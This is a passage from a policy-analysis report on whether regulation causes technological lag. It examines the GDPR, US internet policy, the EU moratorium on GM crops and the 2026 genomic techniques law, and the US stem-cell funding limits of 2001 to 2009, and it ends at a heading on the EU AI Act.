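Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. If the two would otherwise have moved in parallel, any new gap between them measures the law's effect. The number of deals, the amount raised per deal and the total raised all fell in the EU relative to the United States. In the first version of the study, from 2018, the relative declines were 17.6 percent in the number of weekly deals and 39.6 percent in the average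 deal size.

These effects are large, but they may be overstated or temporary. If some investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison counts the same money twice, as a European loss and as an American gain. Some investors may also have postponed deals until they understood the new law. The first version of the study covered only a few months after May 2018, so it gives good evidence of a lag at the start but little evidence about whether it lasted.

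Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They also modeled how developers decide to launch apps and how people choose among them. The model implies that the law reduces both app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third in the long run.

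The loss from fewer launches is greater than it first appears. Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a law that halves the number of launches also prevents some hits. But Bradford points out that some apps are probably only copies of others, and a count of apps gives a copy the same weight as an invention. The law's effect is also harder to isolate for apps than for investment. The GDPR covers apps from any country if they are offered to Europeans, so there is no large group of similar, unaffected apps for comparison. This makes the law's effect difficult to separate from other changes in the store around the same time, including Google's removal of poor or abandoned apps.

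The GDPR can affect products worldwide. When an American developer withdraws an app everywhere because of it, Americans lose the app as well as Europeans. That loss is a real harm of regulation, but it does not put Europe behind. Europeans fall behind in using a technology only if companies withdraw or delay products in Europe alone, as some have done with AI models.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the outside companies whose tools websites install, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these companies for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though they persisted in advertising. The GDPR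 therefore at least temporarily strengthened the American companies that many Europeans hoped it would restrain.

It is harder to say whether the benefits were worth these costs. Privacy has no market price, and for years regulators brought few cases and imposed mostly modest fines. Bradford concedes that, at worst, Europe bore the compliance costs without getting the privacy protection. Enforcement has since become stricter, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, about $1.3 billion.

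Bradford also argues that privacy rules can push companies to invent better products. Her main example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. The change cost Meta billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue, while Apple's own rose. But she calls the change partly a deliberate business strategy, so it is better evidence that privacy can be profitable than that the GDPR made it profitable.

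### American managers and European computers

Europe also gained less from computers than the United States did. After 1995 productivity growth sped up in the United States, especially in industries that relied heavily on information technology, such as retail, but it did not speed up in Europe. If European rules were to blame, American companies in Europe should have suffered from them as well.

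In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen compared thousands of workplaces in Britain, all operating under British and EU law. Some were owned by American multinationals, some by multinationals from other countries and some by British companies. The American-owned workplaces got more output from their computers than the others, and the difference was concentrated in the industries behind the acceleration in American productivity.

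Ownership alone might not explain this, since American companies could have bought the workplaces that were already the best. So the economists followed workplaces that were taken over. Workplaces used computers more productively after an American takeover, but takeovers by multinationals from other countries had no such effect.

They then combined data on computers in firms across Europe with a survey of management practices. Most of the American advantage came from people management, their term for how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff. Firms that reward good performance and move people quickly into new roles can reorganise their work around a new technology, so they gain more from the same computers than firms that change nothing.

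This is strong evidence against blaming the lag on European rules about technology, because the American-owned workplaces faced the same rules. Regulation may still have contributed, since employment law affects how easily a firm can dismiss or reassign people, which may help to explain why European firms developed different habits. The finding also dates from a period when companies were adopting computers and the early internet, and other technologies may depend on management in different ways. Still, it identifies a cause of low gains that repealing a digital law would not remove.

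### What the light approach left unaddressed

The American approach also did harm, mostly to people outside the companies. Chander compares it to the work of nineteenth-century American courts, which, on one influential reading, helped industry grow by changing liability law in ways that hurt the least fortunate. He thinks the internet's innovations were remarkable and that there was "a price to be paid" for them.

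Section 230 produced some of the clearest examples. In 1992 a court ordered *Soldier of Fortune* magazine to pay millions of dollars over an advertisement that had led to a murder, but a website that ran the same advertisement a few years later would probably have owed nothing. In 2008 an appeals court rejected a negligence claim against MySpace, an early social network, over the sexual assault of a 14-year-old girl by someone she met through the site. Congress wrote Section 230 in response to the Prodigy ruling, when the industry was young, and the law later covered companies with hundreds of millions of users.

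The children's privacy law was the only law Congress had passed in response to the Clinton administration's concerns about personal data, and companies avoided it easily. Most sites banned children under 13, and many children lied about their age. Sites for a general audience had no duty to check users' ages, because the law applied to them only if they actually knew that a user was a child. In 2011 Consumer Reports estimated that about 7.5 million children under 13 were on Facebook.

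In 1997 the administration promised to reconsider self-regulation if it failed, and in 2000 the FTC reported that it was not enough. Congress did not act, and according to Bradford it had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law by 2024. Meanwhile the companies became far more powerful and so harder to control, which is the difficulty with late regulation that Collingridge described. Bradford reports that combined federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta rose from $34 million in 2020 to over $55 million in 2021.

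Antitrust enforcement followed a similar course. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but the FTC did not sue to undo the purchases until 2020. It lost in November 2025, partly because the judge found that Facebook by then faced strong competition from TikTok, the Chinese-founded video app. It was too late for the court to remedy any harm the purchases had done to users.

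## Genetically modified crops in Europe since 1998

Europe's approach to genetically modified (GM) crops was roughly the reverse of the United States' earlier approach to the internet. Europe required approval in advance, then approved no GM crops for more than five years. The lag that followed is easy to see, but its causes and cost are harder to establish.

Nearly all GM crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant crops contain a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain pests. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers began planting both kinds widely in 1996.

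### The moratorium and the warnings

Since 1990 the EU had required a safety approval for each GM crop, and by October 1998 it had approved several. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend further approvals until the EU had a stricter law on safety, labelling and the tracing of GM products. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001, according to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004). People called the suspension a de facto moratorium because the five governments had enough votes to block approvals, although no parliament had voted for a ban.

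The Commission used the left-behind argument against the standstill. The European Commission's *Life sciences and biotechnology* (2002) argued that Europe could either live with what others developed or exploit the technology on its own terms, and that "the longer Europe hesitates, the less realistic this second option will be". At the time, European farmers were growing about 12,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with some 50 million worldwide. Liikanen, the commissioner for enterprise, warned in *Commission proposal for comprehensive biotechnology policy* (2002) that Europe had "no time to lose" if it was to catch up. In March 2003 Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, said that unless Europe reacted, it would be "dependent on technology developed elsewhere" within ten years, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission calls on EU Member States to intensify efforts in life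 sciences* (2003).

Busquin wanted to keep the rules, and the Commission planned to finish them in the hope that strict approval and clear labels would reassure the public and restart approvals. A new directive applied from October 2002, laws on labelling and tracing followed in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission ended the moratorium by approving a GM sweetcorn for import.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that a moratorium existed. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found that some member states had banned EU-approved crops without a proper risk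 assessment. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, and a month later both sides had the proceedings suspended.

Approvals later resumed. According to WTO (2010), the EU counted 34 since the panel was set up, while the United States complained that there had been none since August 2010. Almost all the approvals were for importing GM products, mainly as animal feed. After 1998 the EU approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a potato called Amflora. In 2015 it changed the law to let any member state ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries, including France and Germany, did so within months, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

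### What farmers gave up

By 2015 GM crops covered about 12 percent of the world's planted cropland, according to the US National Academies' review *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). EU farmers could in practice grow only MON810, a Bt maize from the American company Monsanto, which the EU had approved in 1998. Most of it grew in Spain, where it reached roughly a third of the maize area. The EU's lag in growing GM crops is large and has not closed in more than 25 years.

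*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) gives the standard estimate of what farmers gain from GM crops. It pooled 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton and found that, on average, the GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farm profits by 68 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. Yield gains and pesticide reductions were much larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones.

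| Average difference from non-GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2% (could be zero) |
| Farm profit | +69% | +64% (could be zero) |

These averages are a poor guide to Europe. The extra yield came from less pest damage, not from more productive plants, so it was largest where pests were worst and other protection was poor. Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones, and profit gains about 60 points higher. The evidence from European fields is thinner and mixed. The National Academies cite one review, covering Spain, the Czech Republic and four countries outside the EU, in which Bt maize yielded about half a tonne more per hectare. Another review they cite found no difference in South Africa, Germany or Spain. They also warn that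 farmers who adopt a new seed early may be better farmers, which would inflate the apparent gain in surveys.

Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, puts the average gain in farm income at $106 per hectare. At that rate, planting GM crops on 10 million hectares, about a tenth of the EU's arable land, would have earned European farmers roughly $1 billion more a year. The EU spends more than 50 billion euros a year supporting its farmers. Brookes works for a consultancy, and his average includes poor countries, where gains are larger, so the true figure for Europe may well be lower.

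The American record also counts against the idea that a country without GM crops falls further behind each year. The National Academies compared yields of maize, cotton and soybeans in the US, the largest adopter, before and after farmers switched to GM varieties. Yields rose throughout, but the committee found no significant change in how fast they rose. Farmers can still profit from GM crops without harvesting more if pest control becomes cheaper or easier.

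Such sums leave out any crop that nobody developed because Europe was closed to it. The German chemical company BASF, for example, gave up a potato resistant to blight, a disease that European growers spray against many times a season. Nobody knows how many other crops there would have been. The same problem arises with the apps that developers never launched after the GDPR.

### What research and industry lost

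The losses in research were larger and came faster. Companies and institutes must test a GM plant in the field before they can apply to sell it, so requests for field trials are a good early measure. Requests rose quickly until 1998, then fell from 254 that year to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002. The United States had 900 to 1,100 a year, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the campaign site GMWatch's copy of a *Nature Biotechnology* article.

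The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because American researchers must file every year, whereas Lheureux and Menrad found that one European request covered 2.6 years on average. Multiplying the European figures by 2.6 gives very roughly 660 trials a year at the peak, so in 1998 Europe was behind the United States but within reach of it. The figure for 2001 would be about 160.

In a survey for the European Commission's *Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2003), 39 percent of companies and research institutes said they had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. The share was 61 percent in the private sector and 23 percent in the public sector. Respondents mainly blamed the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22 percent named legal uncertainty as the main reason, according to Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease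 in GM crop field trials* (2003). If both shares refer to the same respondents, legal uncertainty was the main reason for a little over half of those who cancelled projects.

Europe's general weaknesses explain much of its lag in the internet industry, but less of its decline in genetically modified crops. Investors were abandoning biotechnology in those years, but that hurt medical firms as well, and the Commission reported that medical uses of genetic modification kept progressing while agricultural ones did not. This suggests that the cause was specific to crops. In 2001 Europe had more biotechnology firms than the United States, 1,570 against 1,273, though the American firms earned more than three times as much. Some of the decline would have happened under any law. Lheureux and Menrad found that trials of plants with altered nutrients or industrial uses were declining in the United States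 too, because such plants were hard to develop and sell.

In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It closed two research sites, in Germany and Sweden, and stopped developing crops intended only for Europe. The company cut about 140 European jobs but kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. It blamed a lack of acceptance of genetically modified crops among consumers, farmers and politicians.

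The history of Amflora suggests that the approval system also contributed. BASF's potato produced starch for paper and glue, so shoppers had little reason to care about it. The first application dates from 1996, but the EU did not approve the potato until 2010, well after the moratorium had ended. BASF withdrew it from Europe two years later, and in 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not followed the correct procedure.

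Busquin's forecast was right about GM seeds. Ten years after he made it, the only GM crop that European farmers grew commercially came from an American company. But European companies could still return to the business through acquisitions. Bayer, another German chemical company, bought Monsanto for about $63 billion in 2018 and sold part of its own seed business to BASF. Monsanto became German-owned, but most of the laboratories and skilled jobs stayed in America. Bayer also inherited tens of thousands of American lawsuits over glyphosate.

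### Would Europeans have refused the crops anyway?

If shoppers and supermarkets would have rejected GM crops anyway, the moratorium cost farmers little. There is good evidence that they would have rejected GM *food*. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap, clearly labelled purée of GM tomatoes, and it sold well. But after a food scare in 1998 and 1999, British chains competed to remove GM ingredients from their own products. They started before the ministers agreed on the moratorium, so the moratorium cannot have been the cause.

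Buyers also kept some GM crops out of American fields without a ban. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers rejected it. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly from countries where nearly all soy is GM. Farmers feed it to pigs, poultry and cattle, and EU law does not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Spanish farmers sold their Bt maize for feed without much difficulty. So Europe barely lagged in using GM products. Without the national bans, farmers in the maize regions of France and Italy, where the same pest does damage, would probably have grown Bt maize too. Consumer refusal explains the absence of GM tomatoes and wheat much better than it explains the absence of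 GM maize.

The strict laws that the Commission expected to restore confidence came into force after 2002, but cultivation still did not recover. The remaining obstacle was political opposition, which governments wrote into law in 2015.

### What harm the rules avoided

The best evidence on harm comes from Britain, where the government and the seed industry agreed to delay commercial planting while scientists studied how herbicide-tolerant crops affected farmland wildlife. According to *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, a later study that used the data, the trials covered 187 spring-sown fields: 66 of beet, 55 of maize and 66 of oilseed rape. Farmers sowed half of each field with the GM crop and half with a conventional one, so weather and soil were much the same for both. They controlled the weeds in each half in the way that suited its crop.

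The results, published in October 2003, differed by crop. CORDIS's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* reports more bees, butterflies and weed seeds in conventional beet and rape than in the GM versions, and the opposite in maize. Butterflies were about a quarter fewer around GM rape and 40 percent fewer around GM beet, according to GMWatch's *GM crops worse for environment*. Geoff Squire, who helped coordinate the trials, said ten years of growing these crops would have further reduced wildlife with rape and beet, and increased biodiversity with maize.

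In *Mixed results in GM crop trial*, Walgate attributed the effects on wildlife more to the weedkiller than to the genetic change. Spraying GM beet and rape killed weeds that insects and birds feed on. GM maize did better in the comparison partly because conventional growers used atrazine, a harsher weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw, so some of that advantage would soon have disappeared.

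Europe therefore probably avoided some loss of wildlife in beet and rape fields. It also avoided some of the glyphosate-resistant weeds that emerged where American farmers used the herbicide year after year. But it gave up the benefits of Bt crops, which needed less insecticide. A National Academies committee found that fields of Bt crops tended to have more kinds of insects than sprayed fields. The committee found no substantiated difference between GM and conventional crops in the risk to human health, which was the public's main worry, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems.

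These trials fit the theory of waiting from the opening section well. Britain learned something because it tested the crops on a limited scale while it held them back. Nobody learned anything from the moratorium alone, and it drove away field trials that Europeans could have learned from.

### Golden Rice and the cost outside Europe

Since poor countries stood to gain most from GM crops, Europe's caution may have harmed them more than it harmed Europe. The United States told the WTO panel that the moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In 2002, during a serious food shortage, several governments in southern Africa at first refused American food aid that contained GM maize. The European Commission said their reasons included the possible effect on their trade, as well as health, the environment and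 patents.

The best-known estimate of the harm from such a delay concerns Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene. The body turns this into vitamin A, and a shortage of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), by the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, estimates that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade. People often quote this as a number of lives, but a child's death counts as several decades of lost life, so the estimate implies tens of thousands of deaths.

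Their method uses a version of the option value described earlier. A government that can approve the rice now or wait for more information should wait only if the costs it perceives in approving are large enough. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s and worked backwards from India's failure to approve it. They concluded that the government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year, and they took this as a measure of the opponents' political power.

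The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the rice was ready. The first version, published in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a version with much more came only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and development, have argued that disappointing yields in trials, rather than activists, explain much of the delay. The model treats any such technical problem as opposition. The estimate also depends on how many people would have eaten the rice and how far vitamin A capsules could have replaced it.

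Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, has replied that regulation was itself one reason the breeding took so long, because every genetic change needed its own expensive set of safety tests. This probably added years, though nobody has shown how many. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Asian governments and courts were responsible for the delay. Europe plausibly influenced them, but nobody has measured that influence. The 1.4 million figure is best read as an upper estimate of the harm from delay in India, not as harm caused by the European moratorium.

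### The law on new genomic techniques

Newer methods such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants edited in this way fell under the GMO law, so a small edit needed the same approval as an inserted bacterial gene. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and on 17 June 2026 Parliament approved the Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques.

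The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from the GMO rules once the authorities have verified this. Category 2 plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and member states can ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

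A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. These two traits account for nearly all the measured gains from GM crops, and for the measured harm to wildlife in Britain. The law therefore frees crops whose promised benefits, such as resistance to drought or disease, mostly have yet to be delivered. But low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize are already on sale or in advanced development outside the EU, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

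The left-behind argument helped the law pass. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quoted Jessica Polfjärd, who steered it through Parliament, as saying that members had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security". Opponents objected that the law took away the rights of consumers and small breeders, according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Seed bags of category 1 plants must carry a label but the food need not, so shoppers who refused GM tomatoes in 1999 will have no easy way to refuse these. Patents may also leave small breeders dependent on large companies, which the law addresses mainly through disclosure duties, a voluntary code and further study.

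The rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO law. The European Commission still has to adopt detailed rules for deciding which plants belong in category 1.

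## US limits on embryonic stem-cell funding, 2001–2009

In 2001 the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells but left the research itself legal. This was a narrower restriction than Europe's crop rules, which limited what companies could sell and farmers could plant.

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. They come from an embryo about a week old, and extracting them destroys it. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists hoped to use them to replace cells that patients with Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injuries had lost.

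### Federal money for existing cells only

Since 1996 Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so Thomson used money from the biotechnology company Geron. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) recounts how the Clinton administration tried to make federal funding available. Its lawyers concluded that the ban did not cover research on cells that someone else had already extracted with private money. The NIH invited applications in August 2000, but the new Bush administration put them on hold before the NIH had made any grants.

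On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise that let scientists use federal money to study existing embryonic stem-cell lines, but not to make new lines or study lines made later. A line is a stock of cells that descend from one embryo and can keep multiplying. The limits did not apply to private and state money, but scientists who used it for newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from their federally funded projects.

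The policy opened the first federal funding for the field, and NIH (2001) said it was "pleased". But it was more restrictive than scientists had expected from Clinton's plan, and it tightened as the eligible lines aged. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) promised more than 60 lines. In the Senate debate in the Congressional Record's *Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act of 2007* (2007), Senator Tom Harkin said that only 21 were eligible and that NIH officials put the number in common use at four to six. Laboratories had grown all the eligible lines on mouse cells, which cast doubt on their use in treating patients.

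### What a moral objection changes

Bush objected to taxpayers' money encouraging the destruction of embryos; he did not claim that the research was dangerous. He allowed funding for existing lines because for them "the life and death decision has already been made". The cut-off was 9 p.m. on the day of the speech. Although Harkin called it "totally arbitrary", the date followed from Bush's aim, because a later deadline would have given laboratories a reason to destroy more embryos before it passed.

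The limit was therefore a moral rule rather than a precautionary one, so the theory of waiting does not apply to it. No experiment could show whether an embryo has the moral status that Bush gave it, so the limit could not be loosened in response to evidence the way the gene-splicing guidelines had been. Falling behind is also a weaker objection to a moral rule, since someone who thinks it wrong to destroy embryos may accept a lag behind Britain. In a radio address two days after the announcement, Bush (2001) said that "even the most noble ends do not justify any means".

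Whether the lag did more harm than the policy prevented then depends largely on a moral judgement, on which the two sides disagree. Researchers can still study whether there was a lag, whether the policy caused it and whether it lasted, and they have done so more carefully than for gene-splicing or GM crops.

### Warnings about Britain and Singapore

Warnings that scientists would leave the United States began before the funding limits did. In July 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he would move to Cambridge in England, shortly after Britain voted to permit a wide range of embryo research. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) quoted another Californian scientist, Lawrence Goldstein, who thought an exodus was possible if years passed without federal support.

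Pedersen became the standard example of the Bush policy's effects, though he had decided to leave before Bush announced it. According to Vaughan (2012), he began to think seriously about moving when the NIH terminated his grant application in early 2001. The freeze and the older ban on embryo research led him to leave. A year after he moved, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede" to follow him.

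Concern then turned to Singapore. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers*, a summary of a New York Times report, said that American limits were sending a growing number of top scientists there, including the dean of the medical school at the University of California, San Diego. TIME's *Stem Cell Central* described the city as too small ever to threaten America's overall strength in medical research. Firmer evidence that employers were trying to recruit American stem-cell scientists came from a 2006 survey by Aaron Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). It found that these scientists were significantly more likely to have received job offers in the previous year than scientists in less contentious fields. But the stem-cell scientists may not have accepted the offers, some of which may have come from other American states.

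NIH officials came to agree with the critics. In 2005 Elizabeth Nabel, who ran the agency's heart, lung and blood institute, wrote that the NIH "has ceded leadership in this field", according to California Healthline's *NIH Officials Criticize Bush Administration Policy on Stem Cell Research*. In 2007 the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, a Bush appointee, told senators that the policy had done no harm at first but that the country had been falling behind since 2004, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH chief breaks with Bush on stem cell research*.

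### Counting papers

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) made one of the first measurements in *An international gap in human ES cell research*. They searched a database for articles on human embryonic stem cells published from November 1998 to the end of 2004, read them, and found that only 132 of 1,392 described research that used or created such cells.

Owen-Smith and McCormick classified 32 of these papers from 2002 to 2004 as American, 53 as foreign and 23 as collaborations between the two. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and new American institutions were entering the field about as fast as foreign ones. Owen-Smith and McCormick concluded that the United States was falling behind but that the gap was "surmountable".

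Only 19 of the 132 papers in their data used or created lines that the NIH had not approved, and much of that work took place abroad or in collaborations. But the gap between American and foreign papers was only 21, so access to newer lines could account for much of it.

American scientists' share of stem-cell papers might have fallen under any policy, because their share of all biomedical papers was shrinking as other countries invested more. To provide a baseline, *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine, 2008) compared papers that cited Thomson's 1998 stem-cell discovery with those that cited another landmark of that year, the first paper on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that raised no moral dispute. Up to 2006, American scientists had produced 36 percent of the stem-cell group and 47 percent of the RNA interference group.

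The rivals named in the warnings, Britain, Singapore, Israel and Australia, all did better in stem-cell research than in biomedical research generally, but not significantly better in RNA interference. Singapore's share of stem-cell research was 8.8 times its share of biomedical research. Japan and France lagged in both stem-cell research and RNA interference, so the cause was probably broader than stem-cell policy.

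### Building a counterfactual

Levine's total for the whole period could not show when the gap opened or whether it was closing, but Furman and colleagues measured it year by year. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, drawn from a 2001 NIH report prepared for the Bush administration, and 51 on RNA interference. They counted the papers that cited each one up to 2007 and sorted these by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

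RNA interference suited the purpose for several reasons. American scientists had pioneered both fields, both took off in 1998, and both were exciting parts of cell biology. Laboratories could not easily switch between them, and no government had changed its policy on RNA interference. Before 2001 the American share of the citing papers was also similar in the two fields. In simplified form, the study estimates the ratio

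$$R=\frac{\left(\text{US papers}/\text{foreign papers}\right)_{\text{embryonic stem cells}}}{\left(\text{US papers}/\text{foreign papers}\right)_{\text{RNA interference}}}.$$

If the United States had kept its usual position in stem-cell research, *R* would be 1. The statistical model also adjusts for the calendar year, the age of each founding paper and how often scientists cited that paper overall.

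In 2001 *R* was about 0.49, so American follow-on research was about 51 percent below its expected level. The shortfall averaged 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, then 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero, but estimates for single years are imprecise, so this does not prove that the research had fully recovered.

The August 2001 announcement may not have caused all of the early shortfall in papers. A project takes about six months to a year to reach publication, so the announcement can hardly explain the drop that same year. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 drop to uncertainty after the election of November 2000, and they accept that uncertainty may also have caused some of the later shortfall.

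The second is the choice of comparison. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, American embryonic work fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists who could not get money for embryonic work could switch to adult or animal cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the gap look larger. The smaller gap suggests either that the dispute also discouraged other American stem-cell research or that the main estimate is somewhat too high.

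By all of these estimates, the worst years were the ones Zerhouni called harmless, and the recovery began in the year he said the decline began. He may have been thinking of the quality of the cells. By 2007 there were about 400 stem-cell lines worldwide, but scientists with federal money could use only a few ageing ones.

### How American research recovered

Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to its expected level, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million in donor support by 2006, and kept its embryonic work in separate facilities. Private funding for the field as a whole seems to have roughly matched federal funding, which was about $24 million in 2005.

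Collaboration with foreign scientists also helped. The number of papers Americans wrote with them fell only in 2001, while the number by Americans alone fell much further. A partner in Britain or Israel could work with new cell lines that an American could not study on a federal grant.

State money arrived too late to start the recovery. In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion to stem-cell research. Vaughan says fear of losing more scientists like Pedersen was a driving force behind the measure, so the left-behind argument helped produce the remedy. But lawsuits delayed California's grants, and in December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to fund projects.

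State funding mattered more in later years. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that research output followed similar trends in states with and without their own funding until about 2007. Output then rose sharply in the states that had funded early and declined in those that never did. Some of this difference probably reflects existing strengths, since California and Massachusetts were centres of biology before they began funding stem-cell research.

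### Whether the lag lasted

Vakili and colleagues also tracked the field up to 2010, using 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells. They found a brief early lag and no significant effect on total American output. They grouped other countries by whether their policies were flexible, as in Britain, or constrained, as in Germany, Italy and Japan. The table shows each group's share of the world's papers from about 1999 to 2010.

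| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries had less than half the share of embryonic stem-cell research that their other research would predict. This is good evidence that national rules can make a country lag for many years. The American policy had a smaller effect, probably because it cut off only one source of money. Most of the constrained countries restricted the research itself, so donors and regional governments could not fill the gap.

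The American figure slightly overstates the recovery, because Vakili and colleagues credited a joint paper to every country involved, and almost 30 percent of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author. Some of that work took place abroad. They also cite Moon and Cho, who found that the American share fell in the creation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted most directly, while countries with flexible rules gained.

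*The race is on*, which covers 2008 to 2010, found that American publication was slowing relative to foreign laboratories and fell in the final year. That could be a late effect of the limits or part of the general spread of science to more countries, which Furman and colleagues also found in their comparison fields. The best reading is that the policy caused a severe lag for about three years, and that the US had mostly caught up by 2007, before the policy changed.

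### Reprogrammed cells and the end of the limits

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University showed that four genes could turn ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each reported doing the same with human cells. Scientists could now make many of the cells they wanted without destroying embryos.

Few people had expected this discovery so soon. In April 2007 the Senate debated a rival bill to promote other ways of obtaining such cells, and Harkin warned that these methods might take ten years or more, or never work. The discovery came from Japan, whose strict rules on embryos did not stop it from leading in the technology that replaced much embryonic work. But the discovery was not due to the restrictions alone. Takahashi and Yamanaka chose the genes they tested largely because embryonic stem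 cells use them, so the alternative depended on earlier embryonic research, mostly in mice.

Congress voted to expand the funding in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. Obama lifted the limits on 9 March 2009. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Removing Barriers to Responsible Scientific Research* (2009), he warned that countries which funded the work "may surge ahead of ours" and promised to "make up for lost ground". Furman and colleagues later published evidence that the US had already regained much of that ground. The NIH approved the first new lines in December 2009. Congress kept its own ban on federal funding for creating lines, so scientists still needed private or state money to do that.

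The harm caused by the funding limits is hard to estimate. Pedersen said in 2002 that thousands of people died needlessly for each year the work was postponed. No embryonic stem-cell treatment was in general use by 2009, so any such deaths would result from treatments arriving later than they might have, and nobody has measured that delay. Foreign laboratories also continued the research, and American patients could eventually benefit from their findings.

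Bush kept federal money away from new destruction of embryos, as he had promised. But the policy probably did little to save embryos, because laboratories abroad or with nonfederal funding went on to create hundreds of new lines, and American fertility clinics continued to discard unwanted embryos.

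## The negotiation of the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

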